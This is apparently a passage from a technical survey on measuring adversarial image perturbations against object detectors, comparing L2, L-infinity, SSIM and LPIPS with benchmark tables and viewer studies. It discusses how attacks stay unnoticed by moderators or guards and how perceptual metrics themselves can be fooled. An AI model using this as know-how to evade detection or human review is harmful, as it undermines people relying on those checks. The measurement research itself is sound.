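Even papers that use the same norm can mean different things by ε. In EBAD, ε limits the final perturbation, so when ε is 10, the largest change is 10 grey levels. In CAA, ε limits each step of the search, and the steps can add up to much more than ε. In OSFD, the largest change is 7 when ε is 5.

These are the average norms that Winter and colleagues measured, with L2 converted to the 0 to 1 scale. The last column gives each L2 norm as a percentage of the maximum that its L-infinity norm would allow on a 500 × 375 photograph. It would be 100% if every value changed by the same amount.

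| Attack and setting | L-infinity (grey levels) | L2 | Share of the maximum L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, 10 | 10 | 16.6 | 56% |
| EBAD, 30 | 30 | 48.4 | 55% |
| EBAD, 50 | 50 | 79.5 | 54% |
| CAA, 10 | 43.5 | 18.8 | 15% |
| CAA, 30 | 56.1 | 37.1 | 22% |
| Phantom Sponges, 70 | 90.0 | 38.2 | 14% |

OSFD is missing because the benchmark gives its two norms at different image sizes.

Tripling EBAD's setting from 10 to 30 roughly triples both norms, while tripling CAA's setting nearly doubles L2 but raises L-infinity by only 29%. The table also shows that, as with the patch and the noise, the attack with the larger L-infinity norm can have the smaller L2 norm. CAA at 10 has a larger L-infinity norm than EBAD at 30 but less than half the L2 norm, because only a small share of its changes come close to the largest one.

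### Patches and printed objects

Winter and colleagues left patches out of their benchmark because most are visible by design and are measured by their size, shape or realism. The L2 norm of a patch also depends on the pixels it covers. A mid-grey 50 × 50 patch has an L2 norm of 43 on a white wall and zero on a mid-grey wall, although the detector receives the same patch.

Distance causes a similar problem for printed objects. A sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels in a photograph taken from 10 metres covers about 25 × 25 from 20 metres. Its L2 norm halves and its L0 count falls to a quarter, even though the sticker is the same. Calculating either number would also require a second photograph without the sticker, taken from exactly the same place in the same light.

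It is more useful to report the sticker's physical size, how much of the object it covers, and the distances, angles and lighting conditions under which it works. Nguyen and colleagues describe two further scores for printed attacks. One measures how far each colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. The other, total variation, measures how abruptly colours change between neighbouring pixels, which matters because a camera may not capture fine noise.

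### L-infinity or L2

An L-infinity limit is simple to apply because an attack can enforce it by clipping each value separately, and readers can understand it directly in grey levels. It also doesn't depend on image size. A limit of 8 grey levels allows the same change to each value in a 300 × 300 image as in a 1024 × 1024 one, whereas the largest L2 norm it allows rises from 16.3 to 55.6. Nguyen and colleagues chose a limit of 10 grey levels for their tests because it is typical in the literature, which makes results easier to compare.

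A single pixel value can determine the whole L-infinity norm, which is a drawback. Phantom Sponges has an L-infinity norm of 90 grey levels but an RMS change of only about 13. The norm can also stay the same when the average change falls. Nguyen and colleagues observed that EBAD's average change starts at the limit of 10 grey levels and falls to around 5 after several iterations, but Winter and colleagues still measured a largest change of exactly 10 in the finished images.

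L2 reflects both the number of changes and their size, so reducing either while the other stays the same lowers it. Median smoothing also states its certificates in L2, so an attack's L2 size can be compared directly with the certified radius. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a certificate would need a radius of at least 22.6 to cover every perturbation within an L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels on a 416 × 416 colour image, far more than the 0.36 that Chiang and colleagues used.

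L2 is the better main measure of an evasion budget if the attack searches for a small L2 norm, but reporting L-infinity and the share of changed values as well takes almost no extra work. Suppose a perturbation of a 416 × 416 colour image, with values scaled from 0 to 1, has an L2 norm of 2.0, changes 5% of the values and has a largest change of 20 grey levels. The RMS change among the altered values is 2.0/√(0.05 × 519,168), or about 3.2 grey levels, so a few values changed far more than the rest.

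## Does a smaller L2 norm mean a less visible change?

Scaling down a given pattern of changes lowers its L2 norm and makes it harder to see. But when the patterns or the pictures differ, a smaller L2 norm doesn't always mean a less visible change. Random speckle of five grey levels can stand out against a clear sky and disappear in gravel, although its L2 norm is the same in both. Many researchers therefore also report a score meant to follow human vision more closely, such as SSIM (structural similarity) or LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity).

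### SSIM compares small windows

SSIM compares two images window by window, usually in windows 11 pixels wide, and averages the results. Let μ and μ′ be a window's mean pixel value before and after the attack, and σ² and σ′² the variances. The covariance κ measures how closely the two sets of values rise and fall together. The window's score is:

SSIM = ((2μμ′ + C₁)(2κ + C₂)) / ((μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂))

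The terms with μ compare brightness, and the others compare contrast and structure. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, keep the fraction stable in dark or flat windows. Identical windows score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

If an attack adds random noise with a typical size of s grey levels, the mean barely changes, κ stays near σ², and σ′² becomes about σ² + s². The score is then about (2σ² + C₂) / (2σ² + s² + C₂), so noise lowers it less where the picture varies a lot. The table applies the formula to five perturbations of a 500 × 375 photograph with an average brightness of 128. Each has an L2 norm of 14.7 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is an RMS change of 5 grey levels.

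| Perturbation | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Every value rises by 5 grey levels | 0.999 |
| Noise on strong texture (σ = 30) | 0.99 |
| Noise on faint texture (σ = 10) | 0.91 |
| Noise on a smooth background (σ = 0) | 0.70 |
| Noise squeezed into 1% of a smooth background | 0.99 |

The three middle rows are consistent with masking, a known feature of human vision in which existing texture hides added noise. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) relies on masking to argue that changes to edges and textures are less noticeable than changes to flat backgrounds.

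The last row shows a weakness of SSIM. Concentrating the same L2 norm in 1% of the image produces changes of about 50 grey levels, which would be obvious on a smooth background. The average SSIM is still 0.99 because the other 99% of the image is unchanged. An attack that alters only the area around a distant pedestrian could therefore have a nearly perfect SSIM and still be easy to spot.

Visibility also depends on how coarse the pattern is. From far enough away, a fine pattern of lighter and darker pixels blends into an even tone, while broad blotches of the same strength remain visible. Shuffling the pixels of a blotchy perturbation turns it into fine noise but doesn't change its L2 norm.

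### LPIPS compares a network's responses

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, which compares a neural network's responses to two images. The network is often AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of activations, one for each learned feature.

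LPIPS scales each list to an L2 norm of 1 and subtracts the list for one image from the list for the other. It multiplies each difference by a weight for that feature and adds up the squares. It then averages over the positions in each layer and sums over the layers:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Pₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (aₗₚ − a′ₗₚ)‖₂²

Here Pₗ is the number of positions in layer l, aₗₚ and a′ₗₚ are the scaled lists at position p, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists value by value. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean a larger difference.

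For example, suppose a position has two activations, 3 and 4, and an attack changes them to 4 and 3. The scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights set to 1, the position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the attack had doubled both activations instead, the scaled lists would be identical and the contribution would be zero.

Zhang, Isola and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. They collected 484,000 judgements on patches of 64 × 64 pixels, mostly by showing people a patch with two distorted versions and asking which version was closer to the original. These are the average rates of agreement with people's choices, where guessing would score 50%:

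| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| Features of three classifiers, without fitted weights | 67.0% to 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

The network features closed a third to a half of the gap between L2 and people. Fitting the weights added another 0.3 to 1.5 points on the output of real image-processing programs. SSIM did no better than L2, partly because the distortions included shifts and warps, which SSIM handles badly.

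In the first test, people chose the closer of two distorted patches. To measure whether people notice a change at all, the team ran a second test, in which people saw two patches for one second each and decided whether they were the same. Measures that did well on the first test also tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.928.

### Four attacks in eight settings

Winter and colleagues measured L2, L-infinity, SSIM and LPIPS for four attacks on the VOC2007 test photographs, using AlexNet for LPIPS. The table sorts the attacks by LPIPS and gives the mean and standard deviation of each measure over the images. L2 is converted to the 0 to 1 scale, and L-infinity is in grey levels.

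| Attack and setting | L2 | L-infinity | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, 10 | 16.6 ± 1.5 | 10.0 ± 0 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |
| CAA, 10 | 18.8 ± 1.5 | 43.5 ± 18.1 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.13 ± 0.08 |
| OSFD, made on Faster R-CNN | 30.2 ± 12.1 | 7.0 ± 0 | 0.83 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.08 |
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 | 32.4 ± 12.1 | 7.0 ± 0 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| Phantom Sponges, 70 | 38.2 ± 4.9 | 90.0 ± 14.4 | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
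| CAA, 30 | 37.1 ± 2.8 | 56.1 ± 15.5 | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.31 ± 0.13 |
| EBAD, 30 | 48.4 ± 4.6 | 30.0 ± 0 | 0.53 ± 0.13 | 0.40 ± 0.14 |
| EBAD, 50 | 79.5 ± 8.1 | 50.0 ± 0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 0.62 ± 0.16 |

Winter and colleagues conclude that L2 follows LPIPS more closely than L-infinity does, and that L2 may be the better limit for an attack meant to be hard to see. The averages across the eight settings support the first claim, since the rank correlation with LPIPS is about 0.98 for L2 and about 0.47 for L-infinity.

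L2 puts only one pair in the wrong order. CAA at 30 has a 3% smaller norm than Phantom Sponges, but its LPIPS is about a third higher. One possible reason is that Phantom Sponges concentrates its changes more. LPIPS averages over positions much as SSIM averages over windows, so it may understate how visible a concentrated perturbation is.

There are only eight settings, and they are not independent. Three are the same attack at increasing strength, and a stronger setting of EBAD or CAA raises L2, L-infinity and LPIPS together. Comparing only settings from different attacks leaves 23 pairs. Ranking by L2 gives the same order as LPIPS in 22 of these pairs, while ranking by L-infinity does so in 13, slightly more than the 11.5 expected by chance.

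OSFD has the smallest L-infinity norm in the benchmark, but its LPIPS is nearly double that of EBAD at 10. Winter and colleagues call it an especially compelling example, but it is a poor one for this comparison because its LPIPS includes resizing error and its L-infinity norm doesn't. The conclusion doesn't depend on OSFD, since the rank correlations without it are 0.94 for L2 and 0.31 for L-infinity.

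### Averages and single images

L2 is a poor guide to LPIPS for a single photograph. For CAA at 30, the standard deviation across images is 8% of the mean for L2 and 42% for LPIPS. For EBAD at 10, the figures are 9% and 64%. When EBAD's setting rises from 10 to 30, LPIPS increases only slightly faster than L2, so a 9% difference in L2 should change LPIPS by about 11%. Most of the spread in LPIPS must come from something else, probably differences between the photographs and where the changes fall in them.

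L2 can therefore rank attacks well on average but poorly predict which of two attacked photographs looks worse. This matters for evasion budgets, which start from a norm for each object. Winter and colleagues recommend evaluating perceptibility image by image.

LPIPS and SSIM put the benchmark's eight settings in exactly the same order, so the benchmark gives no reason to prefer LPIPS to SSIM. The two disagree more in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026), which compares two versions of an attack on programs that recognise AI-generated pictures. Both versions had an SSIM of about 0.96, but their LPIPS scores were about 0.24 and 0.38. In the object detector benchmark, an LPIPS of 0.40 went with an SSIM of only 0.53.

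*Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a way to alter photographs so that others can't easily turn them into fake videos. Of the six methods it compares, its own has the worst SSIM, 0.80, but the third-best LPIPS, 0.200. The paper attributes the difference to colour changes that people barely notice but SSIM penalises. This explanation may be right, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm it.

### Where the thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 come from

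Winter and colleagues report that attacks with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hardly perceptible to the naked eye, and that those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts. They base this on their own impressions of the images, call it purely empirical, and say that a proper threshold would need an in-depth study.

The same two numbers appear in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025), which credits them to the paper that introduced LPIPS. The LPIPS paper's main text gives no threshold for visibility, so anyone who cites 0.2 as an established limit should check where it came from.

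Even if the thresholds were right, an attack's average score would not show whether a given image is above or below them. The mean for CAA at 30 is 0.31, but if its scores roughly followed a bell curve, about a fifth of its images would score below 0.2. Under the same assumption, about a tenth of the images for EBAD at 10 would score above 0.2.

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, are more cautious about similar scores. They attacked programs that recognise AI-generated images, changing each pixel value by at most 8, 16 or 32 grey levels, and measured average LPIPS scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 respectively. They write that a low score shows only that the measured distortion is low, and they don't call even the weakest perturbation imperceptible.

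### What people can see

Two images can look different even when the L2 norm of the change is small, or alike even when it is large. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) point out in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that slightly rotating or shifting a 32 × 32 photograph can produce an L2 norm of 15.8 or more, though the picture looks almost the same. A norm of 15.8 here is an RMS change of 73 grey levels.

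Sharif and colleagues also tested whether a small distance ensures that two images look similar to people. They asked 399 people to label small photographs and handwritten digits. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool a classifier, and a third saw images altered to fool both the classifier and people, within norm limits taken from earlier papers. When about 4% of a digit's pixels were changed, people had only a 3% chance of naming it correctly. The researchers ran separate studies for L0, L2 and L-infinity, and concluded that a small distance did not ensure similarity under any of the three.

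The third group's images were deliberately misleading, unlike those from ordinary attacks, and Sharif and colleagues stress that published adversarial examples may still be imperceptible. But detectors can have the same problem when an object is small and faint. Painting over a faint runway 6 kilometres away takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 0.8, by the earlier estimate. A detector that then misses the runway hasn't made a mistake, because a person couldn't find it either.

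Asking people to name an object is a coarse test of visibility, since they can recognise a dog through obvious noise. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) looked for the point where people first notice a difference. Pixel norms, SSIM and distances between network features all failed to match people's judgements. The 3-norm, the cube root of the sum of cubed absolute changes, came closest. It gives large changes more weight than L2 does, but its value still varied considerably at the point where people noticed the change.

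Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, also reject pixel norms as a substitute for human judgement. They published a set of attacked images with viewers' scores and used it to test fifteen other measures of image fidelity.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about network features. The study used seven kinds of perturbation, including L2 and L-infinity attacks, recolouring and small spatial distortions, and asked online workers how perceptible each was at several strengths. LPIPS correlated well with the answers across all seven. This is compatible with the 2019 result, because a measure can rank perturbations roughly correctly even if they don't all become visible at the same value. The two studies also used different images and different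 feature distances.

Large changes can look natural if they suit the picture. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) altered colours or textures to fool classifiers, then showed people an original and an altered image for three seconds and asked which was realistic. People chose the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. But a realistic-looking picture can still differ obviously from the original.

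### Viewer studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies confirm that attacks with the same nominal limit can differ greatly in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that answer questions about images. Ten people each saw 40 attacked images, 10 from each of four attacks with a limit of 16, presumably in grey levels, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. These are the shares of each attack's images that they picked:

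| Attack | Share picked |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 | about 30% each |

Everyone had to pick half the images, so the figures show which attacks are more visible than others but don't measure how often people would spot them unprompted. In a separate test that mixed in unaltered images, people marked 42% of M-Attack-V2's images as altered at a limit of 16, and 27.4% at a limit of 8. Halving the limit reduced the share by only about a third. Some of these answers were probably guesses, because people also marked some unaltered images as altered.

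The placement and design of a patch can matter even more. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared attacked images with clean ones. They identified the attacked image 94.5% of the time for an older patch method, but only 4.2% for IAP, which places and shapes its patches to be hard to see.

None of these studies used photographs altered to fool an object detector. Results from classifiers may not carry over, because an attack that hides a pedestrian may concentrate its changes where a viewer is most likely to look.

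In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants saw bird photographs, either unaltered or attacked with L-infinity limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and judged whether each image was altered. An experiment on detectors could adapt this design with L2 limits instead. Plotting the share of viewers who notice the change on the same L2 axis as the evasion curve would show how many objects an attack can hide before, say, half the viewers notice.

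### Problems with relying on LPIPS

An LPIPS score depends on the network and on the exact formula. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the fitted weights and take the square root of the total. If the original formula with equal weights gives 0.25, theirs gives 0.5 for the same two images. A threshold of 0.2 therefore means something different in each version.

It's also unclear which network is best. In the original tests, networks that classified images better also tended to match human judgements better, with a correlation of 0.64 among networks similar to AlexNet. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which this relationship can be negative, so replacing AlexNet with a more accurate classifier may make the score match human judgements less well.

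LPIPS can also penalise changes that people would hardly notice. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares an attack limited to 8 grey levels with two harmless edits:

| Change | LPIPS |
|---|---|
| Near-lossless JPEG compression | 0.006 |
| Attack with a limit of 8 grey levels | 0.067 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 |

The crop scores slightly worse than the attack on LPIPS, although few people would notice it without comparing the two images closely. L2 can also give a poor score to a change that is hard to see, which is one reason agreement between L2 and LPIPS doesn't prove that either matches human vision.

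The opposite error occurs with stronger JPEG compression. The paper on recognising AI-generated pictures found that JPEG had lower LPIPS scores than the paper's own attacks, even though it introduced significant artefacts. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) found that LPIPS was very good at comparing small patches but matched people's overall quality ratings less well, especially for distortions it had not been fitted to. Attacks on detectors are probably among those distortions.

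### Attacks on the measure itself

LPIPS relies on a neural network (here AlexNet), so small adversarial changes can also distort its score. This is a problem for measuring attacks on detectors, because the perturbation is designed to disturb a network's features. If AlexNet responds to some of the same patterns as the detector, a more effective attack may raise LPIPS even if the change is no more visible to people.

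In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used the features of CLIP and DINO, two networks trained on large image collections, to decide which of two images was closer to a reference image. They then altered the reference image, within an L2 limit of 3, to make the choice wrong. The robust versions of the networks had extra training on attacked images.

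| Network | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| Robust DINO | 90.9% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, large version | 81.7% | 0.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| Robust CLIP, large version | 89.1% | 72.1% | 74.0% | 12.1% |

Each figure is the share of choices that match people's. BAPPS is the set of distorted image patches used to build LPIPS. NIGHTS contains larger synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour and the number of objects.

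The robust versions also matched people's judgments better on clean images, which is unusual because training on attacked images often lowers accuracy on clean ones. Two earlier attempts, R-LPIPS and LipSim, had gained robustness but performed significantly worse on clean images.

The improvement is much smaller on BAPPS, which is the more relevant test for evasion budgets because it concerns noise, blur and other low-level changes. Even robust DINO was right only 18.2% of the time under attack, far worse than guessing. Robustness might also conflict with measuring visibility. The extra training teaches the network to respond almost identically to an image and a copy whose values have changed by up to 4 grey levels, so it might give a low distance to faint noise that people can see on a smooth background.

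An attacker can also optimise for LPIPS directly. Laidlaw and colleagues built attacks that do as much damage as possible within an LPIPS limit. One of them reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier they tested to 2.4% while, in their assessment, staying imperceptible. As with pixel norms, a perturbation that is small by one measure can be large by another, so comparing attacks by LPIPS favours one optimised for LPIPS over one designed for L2. It would be fairer to compare them on a measure that neither optimised, or to test them with viewers.

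### When visibility matters

Sharif and colleagues explain why an attacker would want to avoid being noticed. An airport guard who recognises that someone is wearing a disguise can stop that person whatever the face-recognition system reports. The same applies when a moderator reviews uploaded pictures or an operator watches a surveillance feed. In these cases, an evasion budget is more informative when accompanied by evidence of what the person checking would notice.

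Reviewers usually don't have the original image to compare with. A uniform brightness change may be obvious when two pictures alternate on a screen but invisible when someone sees only the altered one. SSIM and LPIPS compare the altered image with the original, so they may overstate how noticeable a change is in practice. Screen size, viewing distance and viewing time also affect whether people notice a change. Winter and colleagues advise readers to view their sample images at 300% zoom, which a moderator with thousands of pictures to check is unlikely to do.

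If no person looks at the image, the attacker doesn't have to keep the change hard to see. A driverless car's detector processes each camera frame before a passenger could inspect it. Someone who can alter those frames could also black them out, but the system might detect a blank image automatically. The attacker is then limited by what the software's own checks would catch, which neither SSIM nor LPIPS measures.

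Physical attacks are different because people can see the altered object. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that such attacks often use obvious or strange patterns because a camera distorts subtle ones. Its method kept the changes within a small L-infinity limit and, with altered patches, reduced a detector's AP@50 to 4.22%. Even an obvious pattern may not be recognized as an attack, since a passer-by could mistake a sticker on a stop sign for graffiti.
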